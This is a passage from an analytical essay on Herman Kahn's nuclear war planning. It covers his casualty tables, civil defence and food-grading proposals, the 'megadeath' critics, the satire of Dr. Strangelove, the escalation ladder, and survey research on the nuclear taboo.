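Kahn used two rows of the table to explain its purpose. If a few billion dollars could reduce the number of dead from 40 million to 20 million, he wrote, the spending would be well worth it, although no survivor would feel like celebrating. He complained that when a planner says this, people hear him say that *only* 20 million would die, and conclude that he finds those deaths tolerable.

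Casualty figures let planners estimate what it costs to save a life, which they cannot do if they say only that nuclear war would be unthinkable. Suppose that the $20 billion "Luxurious" civil defence programme would cut deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million and, according to Kahn's table, shorten recovery by ten years. If war comes, the programme saves 20 million lives at $1,000 each. If the chance of war is 10%, the expected saving is 2 million lives at $10,000 each, which is still cheap. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected saving is 20,000 lives at $1 million each, and the government of 1960 could probably have saved more people by spending the money on roads or hospitals.

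Kahn also wanted casualty estimates, which measured how well a country protected its people, to help decide what it would fight over. Lewis (2004), in *Its only 20 million killed …*, quotes his claim that military and civil preparations might mean 2 to 20 million casualties instead of 50 to 100 million. Kahn thought this difference could determine whether the Russians felt almost free to act as they wished or felt they had to be careful. A president willing to lose 30 million people rather than abandon Western Europe can threaten war if the likely toll is 20 million, but not if it is 40 million. Lewis, an arms control specialist, noticed that the 20 million figure persisted. In 1980 the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne wrote that the right offensive strategy, together with defences at home, should hold American casualties to about that level and so make American threats more credible.

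### The price of Europe

Kahn asked many Americans to suppose that the Soviet Union had attacked Western Europe, and to name the most American deaths they would accept to keep their country's promise to retaliate. At first they usually said the United States would keep its word however many people died. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most of them named a figure between 10 and 60 million, and the answers clustered towards the top of that range. Sixty million was about a third of the US population at the time.

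Kahn chose the people and led the conversation, so this was hardly a survey, and fifteen minutes with him may have changed their answers considerably. But the exercise showed that people who began by saying there was no limit turned out to have one. That supported his warning, in a 1960 article, that the United States might soon be unwilling to accept a Soviet retaliatory blow "no matter what the provocation".

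### Grading the food

Kahn applied the same kind of accounting to individual meals in his plan for contaminated food. The cleanest grade would go to pregnant women and children, and a more contaminated one to people over forty. The two grades in between, a high-priced B and a low-priced C, would be available to everybody. How much strontium people ate would therefore depend partly on their age and partly on what they could afford.

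The rule about age has a biological basis. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post that defends Kahn against nearly all his critics, explains that adults take up about an eighth as much strontium as young children because their bones have finished growing. The post also reprints an exchange from a June 1959 congressional hearing in which Kahn suggested accepting "something like 50 to 100 sunshine units in our children". Representative Holifield replied that the committee preferred "strontium unit" because some members were allergic to the word "sunshine".

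Kahn also told the committee that nobody had ever seen a bone cancer directly attributable to less than about 20 to 30 microcuries of radioactive material in the bone. The blog post cites this as evidence for a safe threshold. But a small rise in cancer spread over millions of people would be very hard to detect from individual cases, and radiation protection authorities generally assume that no dose is entirely safe.

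### "Megadeath" and the men who were supposed to say it

The word megadeath does not appear in *On Thermonuclear War*, though people sometimes credit Kahn with inventing it there. The book gives deaths in millions, and dictionaries date the word to 1953. It is usually taken for planners' jargon, modeled on megaton, but Kahn denied this in a 1982 interview, saying, "I know of no analyst who uses the term megadeath." He said that the peace movement used it and thought the analysts did. Kahn can't have known how every analyst talked, but the word was plainly useful to critics because it summed up what they disliked about the planners.

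Marcus Raskin, a former member of the National Security Council staff, published "The Megadeath Intellectuals" in The New York Review of Books in November 1963. The essay, which uses the word "megadeath" only in its title, reviews *The Arms Debate* by Robert Levine, a RAND economist who had sorted the strategists into five schools. Raskin was mainly interested in who paid the strategists. He reported that professors consulted for the Defense Department and similar agencies at $50 to $100 a day, and could get as much as $300 from corporations that depended on government money, such as missile makers.

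Raskin argued that a relatively small number of weapons was enough to deter a Soviet attack, so the military and its suppliers needed a theory to justify making more. In his view, Kahn and others provided one by arguing that thermonuclear war was practical. He recommended reading their work as a social scientist might read a Cadillac advertisement, for what it reveals about the society that produced it.

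Despite that title, Raskin wanted *more* numbers from Levine, at least about weapons, budgets and damage. He complained, as Kahn could have, that Levine never said how many weapons each policy would need or what damage they would do, and he thought this made the whole discussion seem metaphysical.

Albert Wohlstetter, one of the leading nuclear strategists, replied in The New York Review of Books the following month that Raskin's essay attacked strategists personally and barely addressed their arguments. He argued that people may believe something because of their job, or take the job because of what they believe, and that neither shows whether they are right. Two of the experts Raskin quoted with approval had taken Defense Department money, and the government had paid Raskin himself to work on disarmament. Wohlstetter added that strategists had developed their theories of restraint, such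 as sparing cities, when the official doctrine of the government that funded them called for massive retaliation.

Wohlstetter was right that people's salaries don't refute their arguments. But outsiders have more reason to ask about money when they can't check the work, and Green soon complained that nobody could check Kahn's casualty figures.

### Whether to count at all

"Megadeath" runs together three objections, and Kahn's practices are not equally exposed to them.

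One objection to counting the dead is that it treats lives as exchangeable. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows made this argument during the 1991 Gulf War, writing of "the obscene mathematics of death". She asked whether it was worse to kill 300 women and children in an air raid shelter or 28 American soldiers with a missile, and whether comparing the numbers could answer that. She wrote that the usual defence of the Hiroshima bomb would be compelling if one could weigh civilians against soldiers and Japanese against Americans, and if there had been no other choices.

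This does little to discredit the table. A doctor can want fewer patients to die without thinking that one patient can replace another, and the same is true of someone who prefers 20 million dead to 40 million. The food plan is more open to the objection. Most parents would give the cleanest milk to the children, but letting the poor eat food with more strontium because it is cheaper is much harder to defend. The polling is the most open to the objection, because it asks people to trade American lives for the freedom of Europeans and leaves out the Russians who would die in the same war.

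Another objection is that large numbers dull feeling, an effect psychologists have since studied as psychic numbing. Nobody who reads down the column feels eighty times worse at the bottom than at the top. According to Wohlstetter's extracts, Kahn thought that people in the early 1950s had found it hard to tell 2 million deaths from 100 million, but that by the end of the decade they could. A critic might call this getting used to the idea, but feeling the same horror at 2 million deaths as at 100 million is also a kind of numbness, because the other 98 million deaths make no difference to it. Pleasant words can dull feeling without any figures, as "sunshine unit" did.

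The remaining objection is that the figures are guesses presented as calculation. Kahn worked hardest to answer this one, and his preface was right that words can be vaguer than guesses. An official who predicts "heavy losses" may mean 2 million while his listener imagines 50 million, and they may never find out that they disagree. But Kahn's only defense against the charge of false certainty was his use of hedges such as "might" and "about".

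A reader would understand from these words that 20 million might turn out to be 15 or 30 million, but not that it might be 80 million because the analysts left something out. Kahn knew about that danger. He wrote that the results of attacks "are not really mathematically predictable", that no one could accurately calculate the upper and lower limits, and that laymen and narrow professionals were wrong to treat the matter as simple engineering. But he wrote this on page 195, and the table on page 20 gives its figures without even an "about". His range for a "likely" attack, from 2 million to 90 million dead, covers six of the table's seven rows.

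Kahn's hedging shows that he didn't pretend to know the casualty figures, but it doesn't make them reliable enough for everything he wanted to do with them. To argue for shelters, he only needed to compare two rows of the table, and that comparison can still hold when the estimates are wrong. If every figure should be twice as high, the choice is between 40 million and 80 million dead, and shelters still halve the toll. But a president deciding whether to threaten war over Europe has to know the toll itself. A president who would accept 30 million deaths, and goes to war expecting about 20 million, has made a terrible mistake if the true figure is 40 million.

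## Dr. Strangelove and the satire of the nuclear strategist

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, released in January 1964, General Turgidson urges the American president to launch an all-out nuclear attack and promises "no more than ten to twenty million killed, tops". The resemblance to Kahn's tables is deliberate. Kubrick had met Kahn and took phrases from *On Thermonuclear War*, and many people have since assumed that the title character, a mad German scientist who advises the president, is a portrait of Kahn. Kubrick took the plot from someone else and first meant to film it as a serious thriller.

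### From thriller to comedy

Peter George, a Royal Air Force officer, published the novel *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In it, General Quinten, an American bomber commander whose mental breakdown nobody has noticed, sends his planes to attack the Soviet Union. He uses a war plan that lets commanders at his level retaliate if an enemy strike has killed their superiors. Quinten thinks war is coming anyway and wants to strike while the Soviet long-range missiles are out of action. *The Biography of the Film*, a thesis chapter on the adaptation, notes that this reasoning persuades Quinten's assistant enough that he considers keeping the recall code from the president. The president helps the Soviets hunt down the bombers and agrees to sacrifice Atlantic City if one gets through. In the end neither side loses a city, and the president decides that war "will become profitless"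 once both sides have missiles that retaliate automatically.

Nuclear strategists took the book seriously. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND, thought it explained how a war might start better than any nonfiction then available. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) supposed that George had made up the crucial details about the Air Force, and was impressed that anyone could make up a story so plausible. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn accepted the novel's lesson that no safety system is foolproof, but dismissed the possibility that a rogue general would launch an attack.

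Kubrick began reading about nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, and by mid-1963 he owned 70 or 80 books on it. He said he wanted to dramatise the subject because it was the only social problem from which people had no chance to learn by experience. He also worried that the bomb had become an abstraction to the public, a concern similar to Kahn's complaint about phrases like "mutual annihilation".

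Kubrick ran into trouble when he tried to imagine the scenes in full. Maland (1979), in *Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, quotes him as saying that he kept throwing out ideas because people would laugh, then realised after a month or so that these were "the things which were most truthful". The finished film has several such moments. When the president telephones the Soviet premier to warn him about the bombers, they argue about which of them is sorrier. A British officer works out the recall code but can't ring the president because he has no dime for the pay phone. People do run out of change in emergencies, but a thriller writer would cut that detail to protect the suspense. Kubrick decided to make a "nightmare comedy" and hired the satirical novelist Terry Southern to help write it. An executive at Columbia Pictures, the distributor, sent word that New York did "not see anything funny about the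 end of the world".

Kubrick also disagreed with George about deterrence. George thought a sensible president could keep the peace by threatening mutual destruction, so his novel ends with the danger past. In Kubrick's version, one bomber gets through and everyone dies.

The comedy also removed Quinten's strategic case for attacking, which readers of the novel have to answer. His replacement in the film, General Jack D. Ripper, attacks because he believes that communists are fluoridating the water to contaminate Americans' "precious bodily fluids", a belief the audience can dismiss without an argument.

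### The machine Kahn rejected

In *Red Alert*, published two years before Kahn's book, the Soviets had already buried a doomsday device under the Ural Mountains. So Levin is not quite right to say in the Washington Examiner that the film's idea came straight from Kahn. But Kubrick did use the reasoning Kahn had worked out for such a machine.

Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the passage in which Kahn asked readers to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

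Kahn then judged the machine by whether it was frightening, inexorable (certain to be carried out), persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, the six properties he thought a deterrent should have. It does well on most of them, and in theory it is the "ideal" way to prevent a direct attack, but it is not controllable enough. If deterrence breaks down, Kahn wrote, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a switch for the country's leaders would not help much, because nobody would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

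Kahn was using the doomsday machine to criticise a real policy. The Eisenhower administration had threatened "massive retaliation", an all-out nuclear strike in answer to any serious provocation, and Levin explains that for anyone who believed in that threat, the doomsday machine was its perfect form. Kahn then described a milder device, the "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically destroy both countries, but not the rest of the world, if deterrence failed. He thought this idea was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

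In the film the Soviets have built a doomsday machine. Their ambassador explains that it cost a small fraction of a year's defence spending and that they feared a "doomsday gap" (dialogue reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *38th Anniversary of Dr. Strangelove*, 2002). Strangelove, like Kahn, opposes such a device. He tells the president that he once commissioned a study of one from the "Bland Corporation" and rejected it because it would go off even if the attack was an accident.

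Kubrick's machine is also defective because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. The premier was saving the announcement for a party congress the following week. Strangelove protests that this defeats the whole purpose, and in Kahn's terms he is right, because a threat can't persuade people who have never heard of it. A single bomb is also enough to set off the film's machine. With Kahn's threshold of five, the one bomber that gets through would not have triggered it, but an attack by Ripper's whole wing would have.

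Kahn did not expect anyone to build a doomsday machine. He argued that the American and Soviet governments both had too much to lose, and he was surprised at how unanimously people found the idea unacceptable. Maland points out, however, that some scientists and engineers told Kahn it was a great idea, a response Kahn called "disquieting". Kahn had also predicted that if one side built a doomsday machine, the other would rush to build its own, so the ambassador's "doomsday gap" is a fair extension of his reasoning.

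### Acceptable losses and mineshafts

After the president learns that Ripper's bombers are on their way, Turgidson recommends destroying as many Soviet missiles as possible. He expects the Soviets to retaliate when they see the bombers, so he wants the United States to strike first. He offers the president a choice between "two admittedly regrettable but nevertheless distinguishable postwar environments", one with 20 million dead and the other with 150 million. Kahn's heading had been "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States".

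Kahn had complained that when he argued for shelters, people heard him calling 20 million deaths acceptable. In the film, General Turgidson does call them acceptable, while arguing for an attack. The portrayal is unfair to Kahn's argument for shelters. It is less unfair to his position on Western Europe, because he wanted the United States to be able to threaten nuclear war over the region, and Turgidson is the sort of general who would carry out that threat.

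Turgidson's arithmetic also leaves out the doomsday machine, which the ambassador has not yet mentioned. His two figures imply that attacking would save 130 million lives, but with the machine in place either choice would kill everyone then alive, more than three billion people. Peierls had criticised Kahn's calculations for a similar kind of omission.

After the doomsday machine goes off, Strangelove proposes that several hundred thousand people live in deep mines until the radiation fades, with the country's leaders among them and ten women to each man. Kahn had suggested putting factories underground and sheltering New Yorkers in caverns during an attack, a plan that Ghamari-Tabrizi, like Kahn's earlier critics, finds far-fetched. Unlike Strangelove, who is choosing a few people to outlive everyone else, Kahn meant to protect ordinary people in a war that most of the world would survive.

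Turgidson immediately worries about a "mineshaft gap", in which the Soviets save more people and come out stronger. This is the film's best joke about Kahn, because the worry follows from his own theory. If American shelters make American threats more believable, Soviet shelters do the same for Soviet threats, and each side has reason to resent the other's shelters.

### Whose jokes were they?

Ghamari-Tabrizi argues that Kubrick copied Kahn's humour more than he satirised it. She finds that the grotesque comedy of *Dr. Strangelove* "derives from Kahn" and that both men thought sick humour loosened people's inhibitions.

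Kahn's briefings support her. In one, he considered how the United States could look willing to punish the Soviets but assure them the punishment would be limited. His solution was to make command of the bomber force hereditary and give it to someone like General Curtis LeMay, who would certainly hit hard. LeMay's assistant, also a hereditary post, would shoot him when war broke out. Kahn told a group of bomber officers that they had "wargasms" instead of war plans, and Kubrick opened his film with a bomber refuelling in mid-air to the tune of "Try a Little Tenderness". In the doomsday chapter, Kahn imagined each superpower programming its machine with a list of forbidden acts, and guessed that the first paragraph of each list would forbid the enemy to build a doomsday machine.

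Kubrick could still be attacking Kahn while borrowing his jokes. Kahn laughed at bad strategies because he thought there were better ones, but Kubrick's film doesn't offer any. Its president, the most reasonable man in the room, is close to useless, and Maland thinks Kubrick wanted audiences to see that the whole situation was absurd.

Kahn liked the film. After a special screening, he joked to Kubrick that all the borrowed lines should entitle him to a royalty. Kubrick took him seriously and answered sternly, "It doesn't work that way."

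Writers still disagree about how much of Kahn is in the title character. Maland sees a composite of Kahn, the physicist Edward Teller, who promoted the hydrogen bomb, and Henry Kissinger, who had a German accent and had written a book on nuclear strategy. Maland also suggests the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. The American Conservative traces the Doomsday Machine to Kahn but very little of Strangelove's character, and the Linda Hall Library says Kahn was "patently" not the model. Peter Sellers, who played Strangelove, named von Braun, who had built rockets for the Nazis before he built them for the United States. Kahn was a fat, cheerful man from New Jersey with no Nazi past, so the accent, the wheelchair and the arm that keeps rising in a Hitler salute can't have come from him. The film did take the Bland Corporation from Kahn, and it gave his casualty figures to Turgidson.

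### The reviews

Bosley Crowther, the chief film critic of The New York Times, thought much of the film brilliant but was troubled by its "contempt for our whole defense establishment", including the president. He called it the most shattering sick joke he had ever come across. The Quincy Institute's *On Missing Dr. Strangelove* (2023) quotes his complaint that when nearly everyone in a film is stupid, insane or psychopathic, "I want to know what this picture proves". He criticized the film again on 2 February in a piece headed "Is Nothing Sacred?" Philip Scheuer of the Los Angeles Times sat through it twice and, according to the paper's *Throwback Thursday* (2014), said he would sooner drink hemlock. TCM's *The Critics' Corner on DR. STRANGELOVE* quotes The Washington Post's reviewer as saying that no communist could dream of a more effective anti-American film.

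Three years earlier, critics had found Kahn's jokes about mass death sick, and now Crowther said the same of a film that mocked Kahn. The social critic Lewis Mumford replied in a letter that The New York Times printed on 1 March. He wrote that the country was sick, not the film, because a supposedly moral and democratic nation had adopted its nuclear policy without even pretending to debate it in public. He called the film "the first break in the catatonic cold war trance". Rosenbaum, then a student and later a well-known film critic, similarly wrote that people who called the comedy sick were confusing the disease with the diagnosis. Mumford's defence works for Kubrick, but Kahn could also have used much of it, since he had published his book partly because he thought the public should debate nuclear policy.

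The film outraged fewer people than its admirers had expected. Susan Sontag recalled in her Partisan Review column *Theater, Etc* (1964) that liberal intellectuals at the previews had feared mobs would storm the cinemas. But there were no pickets, and publications from The New Yorker to the Daily News reviewed it favorably. The film set records at one New York cinema but did less well in smaller cities, and it finished fourteenth at the American box office that year. Robert Hatch, in a review excerpted in The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, worried that people who already agreed with Kubrick would cheer and others would only resent him.

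### What the satire did to the argument

Kubrick was closer to the truth than Kahn about whether a rogue general could start a nuclear war. Kahn had dismissed that possibility in 1962, and LeMay took a personal interest in *A Gathering of Eagles* (1963) because he wanted the film to explain the safeguards against accidental war. Half a century later the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in The Nation, wrote that American officers had in fact been able to start a third world war on their own. Safeguards became stricter after that period, but Schlosser thinks they still haven't removed the risk entirely.

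The weakness was hard to fix because two of Kahn's six properties, being inexorable and being controllable, conflict. If only the president can order retaliation, an enemy might prevent it by killing the president. Lindley (2009), in teaching notes on the film, explains that letting base commanders launch makes retaliation more certain but weakens central control. That loss of control lets Ripper order an attack on his own. When the president asks how this could have happened, Turgidson replies that it isn't fair to "condemn the whole program because of a single slip-up". The Soviet Union later built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure its missiles could be launched even if its leaders were dead. It kept the system secret, as the Soviets do in the film. Unlike the film's doomsday machine, Perimeter could not destroy all life, and by most accounts officers in a bunker had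 to take the final step.

The film did much less justice to the analysts. Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, points out that Ripper starts the war, and that Strangelove has even advised against the machine that finishes it. But Strangelove gave the film its title, and people came to use his name for anyone who calculated the effects of nuclear war. The Spectator's *Tailpiece* (May 1965) reported that cinema fans and disarmers alike knew he was supposed to be Kahn, but noted that the real man, who was fat and laughed easily, didn't match the character. An essay in The New York Review of Books that year opened with the claim that Kahn "is Dr. Strangelove". Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* (2023) still called him the "real Dr Strangelove", in quotation marks.

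A comedy is also hard to refute. The philosopher Sidney Hook had written about eighty pages to refute *Fail-Safe*, a novel in which a technical fault sends American bombers to Moscow. Robert Brustein, reviewing *Dr. Strangelove* in The New York Review of Books, mocked the effort and warned Hook not to repeat it, because this film was openly a sick joke and rested less on verifiable facts than on "unconscious terrors". Hook replied in the same magazine that he had checked *Fail-Safe* because it was presented as true. He added that people who merely emoted about an irrational problem were making a philosophy out of "their incapacity to think".

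Brustein was right that nobody should fact-check a joke, but for the same reason the joke can't settle whether Kahn was wrong. Some viewers have treated it as if it did. Peierls and Green had questioned Kahn's figures with arguments that he or anyone else could try to answer. Someone who knows Kahn only as Strangelove has no such arguments, and may well believe that he wanted a doomsday machine, a mistake Air Force Magazine was still correcting in 2014.

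## Did planning for nuclear war make it more likely?

A 1965 review of Kahn's new book, *On Escalation*, in The New York Review of Books opened by calling him Dr. Strangelove, but the rest was kinder. The reviewer found Kahn mellower than before and rather missed the old sick humour. The reviewer also made a more serious charge than callousness, that Kahn had made nuclear war seem ordinary. People feared that the more ordinary it seemed, the more likely it would become. "For most people," the reviewer wrote, "its unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability."

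The charge that planning for nuclear war made it more likely does not depend on whether Kahn was tactful or his figures were right. It is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can support or weaken it, though nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without him.

### The escalation ladder

Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". He compared it to chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a crisis either side could usually win by doing a little more, provided the other side didn't then do more as well. His ladder lists 44 steps from a minor quarrel to all-out war, in seven groups:

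| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn declarations |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 (rung 9) |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Partial evacuation of cities (rung 17) |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A local nuclear attack to set an example (rung 21) |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A demonstration strike on the enemy's homeland (rung 26) |
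| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | "Spasm or insensate war" (rung 44) |

More than half the rungs on Kahn's ladder come at or after the first deliberate nuclear attack, where most people imagined only one step. In *On Escalation*, Kahn argued that annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident, but that nations might choose to climb towards it, deciding at every rung. He wrote that none of the paths up the ladder was "necessarily or inexorably to be followed". The reviewer agreed that escalation was not automatic, but doubted that anyone could climb down once the two sides had begun destroying each other's cities. Rosenblatt (1965), in *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, compared Kahn's metaphors to the smoked glass people need to look at the sun.

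Kahn placed a threshold he called "nuclear war is unthinkable" between rungs 9 and 10 of his escalation ladder. Below it, people don't seriously believe that a nuclear war could happen. So he agreed with his critics that unthinkability was a real restraint, but he expected a bad enough crisis to remove it, regardless of what anyone had written.

Kahn also sympathised with those who feared that the more both sides believed in nuclear bargaining, the more likely they were to try it and lose control. His answer was that countries would escalate anyway, so they might as well know the risks. The reviewer called this answer "not such a bad one". Some evidence for it comes from a later period, when officials had largely stopped thinking about the weapons. Bracken (2012), in *The Second Nuclear Age*, recalls that in 2007 the US Air Force flew six live hydrogen bombs from North Dakota to Louisiana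 because nobody had removed the warheads, and that an inquiry blamed years of inattention. But Kahn assumed that planning does not change the number of crises, and his critics disputed that.

Planning could make war more likely in several ways. Leaders who expect their country to survive may take more risks. An adversary that sees shelters going up may conclude that it is about to be attacked. And a public that keeps hearing about small nuclear wars may stop being horrified by them.

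### Would shelters make leaders bolder?

In *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn replied to the worry about reckless leaders. He wrote, in a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, that if both superpowers had agreed to keep only defensive forces, neither could be "so certain of its defenses" that it would risk provoking the other.

This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument for civil defence. Kahn wanted shelters partly so that a president could believably threaten war over Western Europe. Shelters too unreliable to make a president bolder would also be too unreliable to make that threat believable. His position requires a president bold enough to stand firm over Europe but too frightened to start trouble, and a shelter programme can't easily create that boldness without reducing the fear.

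The numbers show how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose that without shelters there is a 10% chance of a war that would kill 40 million Americans. The expected loss is

0.10 × 40 million = 4 million

If shelters cut the toll to 20 million, the expected loss falls to 2 million, and it returns to 4 million only if the chance of war doubles from 10% to 20%. That margin is wide, but it counts only American deaths. If the war would also kill 40 million Soviet citizens, with or without American shelters, the expected loss without shelters is 8 million. With shelters, the war would kill 60 million people in total, so a chance of war of about 13% would cancel the benefit.

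The United States never built enough shelters to test this properly. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, close to the price of Kahn's "Cheap Starter Set". Most of the money was for finding, marking and stocking shelter space in existing buildings. A public argument followed, much of it about whether a family would be justified in shooting neighbours who tried to get into its shelter. A Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, argued that it would. Life magazine told its readers that 97 out of 100 people could survive if they prepared.

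Enthusiasm for shelters faded quickly, and the government never carried out anything like Kahn's $20 billion programme. Kennedy asked for almost $700 million for the following year, and Congress gave him less than a fifth of it. The House passed a shelter bill in 1963, but the Senate shelved it the next year. By then surveyors had found space for roughly 100 million people, much of it without food or water, and perhaps 200,000 households had their own shelters.

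One episode does suggest that presidents consider civil defence when deciding how boldly to act. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked his civil defence chief whether people within range of the missiles could be moved before the United States invaded Cuba. Both Kahn and his critics would have expected him to ask this. Kennedy learned that little could be done in time, and he didn't invade, for many reasons.

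Kahn's own evidence suggested that discussing nuclear war could encourage restraint. He often asked audiences what the president would do if the Soviets destroyed New York City and nothing else. Around 1960, he wrote, large majorities expected an all-out attack or something close to it, without further communication with Moscow. By 1965 almost nobody did, and most people said the president should get on the Hot Line. Kahn credited "serious and fictionalized discussions" with teaching people that such a crisis might be controlled. But his audiences had also lived through the Cuban missile crisis by then, and nobody could have suggested the Hot Line in 1960 because it didn't exist until 1963.

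### What an adversary sees

In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn wrote that the United States should not make the Soviets feel any less secure than necessary, in case they concluded "better a fearful end than an endless fear". He proposed protecting American bombers and missiles. If they can survive a surprise attack, the United States can risk waiting in a crisis, and the Soviets, who know this, can risk waiting too.

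That works for missiles, but protecting cities is different because a country that wants to strike first must expect some retaliation from whatever weapons it fails to destroy, and shelters reduce the damage. Shelters therefore look threatening when their owner also has weapons that could destroy most of the enemy's forces. Switzerland built shelter places for nearly its whole population without alarming other countries, because it had no nuclear weapons.

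Kahn's critics feared that the Soviets would see American shelters as preparation for war. In the 1970s American hawks reasoned the same way about Soviet shelters and evacuation plans, which they took as signs that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Evidence that American shelters alarmed the Soviets is much weaker, perhaps because there were so few of them. The CIA studied the Soviet programme and concluded in 1978 that it was unlikely to embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

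The "missile gap" is a better example of a frightening story that changed government policy. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Kahn had been a consultant to the Gaither Committee, which warned of the danger to American bombers in a secret report that November and proposed spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have as many as 500 missiles by the early 1960s, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a gap by boasting. Kahn wrote that the Soviets might be able to blackmail the West if the gap proved real. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election.

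The missile gap wasn't real. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. The United States still went ahead with its build-up, to 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. Fear of the gap explains only part of this, since Eisenhower had started both programmes and the armed services wanted them. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year to protect Fidel Castro's government, but most historians think he also wanted to make up for the Soviet Union's weakness.

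False belief in a Soviet missile lead thus helped to produce an American one, which contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. (Critics of race rhetoric about AI fear something similar.) Kahn had only a small part in this, and the belief spread mainly through bad estimates and election speeches. Photographs finally disproved it by providing better detail.

Rehearsing a nuclear war plan can also alarm an adversary. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, "Blue" used a few of them to stop an invasion by "Orange", but Orange kept advancing. According to the official report, quoted in Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), Blue then requested another round and carried it out on the morning of 11 November, when the exercise ended. Meanwhile, some people in the Soviet Union were readying real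 nuclear forces in case the West was about to strike.

A board of presidential advisers later judged that during the exercise the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for twelve years to have the board's report released, considers it proof that the scare was real, though historians still disagree vehemently about how dangerous it was. The Soviets were reacting to military activity during a very tense year, and they were much less likely to mistake a book for an attack, even one like Kahn's that set out a 44-rung ladder of escalation.

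### Does talk weaken the taboo?

The reviewer of *On Escalation* thought the public had already got used to nuclear weapons. If the president used "little" atomic bombs in Vietnam tomorrow, the reviewer asked, "who will be shocked?"

Kahn answered that using the weapons would destroy the restraint, which he wanted to preserve. He wrote in *On Escalation* that once a war had started, the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them was clearer and more easily understood than any other. Two or three uses would weaken it badly, perhaps permanently. He thought it would be "extremely shortsighted and imprudent" for the United States to cross it for strategic or tactical convenience.

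But he also set out the "coldly considered" case for using nuclear weapons to punish an aggressor, and warned that if the West refused for too long to consider using them, its forces might develop weaknesses that tempted the Soviets. A critic could fairly reply that in the same book he was both defending the line and getting people used to discussing exceptions to it.

The United States never used a nuclear weapon in Vietnam, although it fought there until 1973 and was failing to win. In 1966 a few scientists who advised the Pentagon were alarmed when a senior official remarked that it might be useful to throw in a nuclear bomb now and then to keep the enemy guessing. They worked through the military consequences in detail and concluded that there were few good targets and that American bases would be dangerously exposed if the other side also used nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that their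 study changed any decision, but it does show that detailed analysis can supply arguments against nuclear use to people who would not listen to moral ones.

Since then political scientists have tried to measure the taboo directly. As Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains, if people regard an act as taboo, it should be hard to change their minds by changing its costs and benefits.

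Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons at a laboratory in Syria. The government could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. For the conventional strike, the researchers randomly varied the chance:

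| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 19% |
| 70% | about 39% |
| 45% | about 51% |

When nuclear weapons offered no advantage, about four in five people avoided them. When the military advantage was large enough, half of them chose nuclear weapons, and more than three-quarters of that group said they would approve if the president had already ordered the strike. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion was weak and had few features of a taboo.

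Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino made the choice much harsher in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same toll as Pearl Harbor. The war that follows stalls, and the president can either continue the invasion, which would probably kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and support fell only to about 48% when it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many. Roughly 60% said they would approve of the attack in either case. Support was higher, at about two-thirds, for a conventional bombing that killed 100,000, so some people did object to using nuclear weapons.

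Later experiments have produced similar results. Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India and found that they did not object more when another country used the bomb, contrary to what American officials had assumed since 1950. In a summary published in Lawfare, Schwartz put support for a strike by a foreign country at between 37% and 54%. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Support for a strike could also depend on how people compared the options, which matters for anyone who presents casualty figures side by side, as Kahn did.

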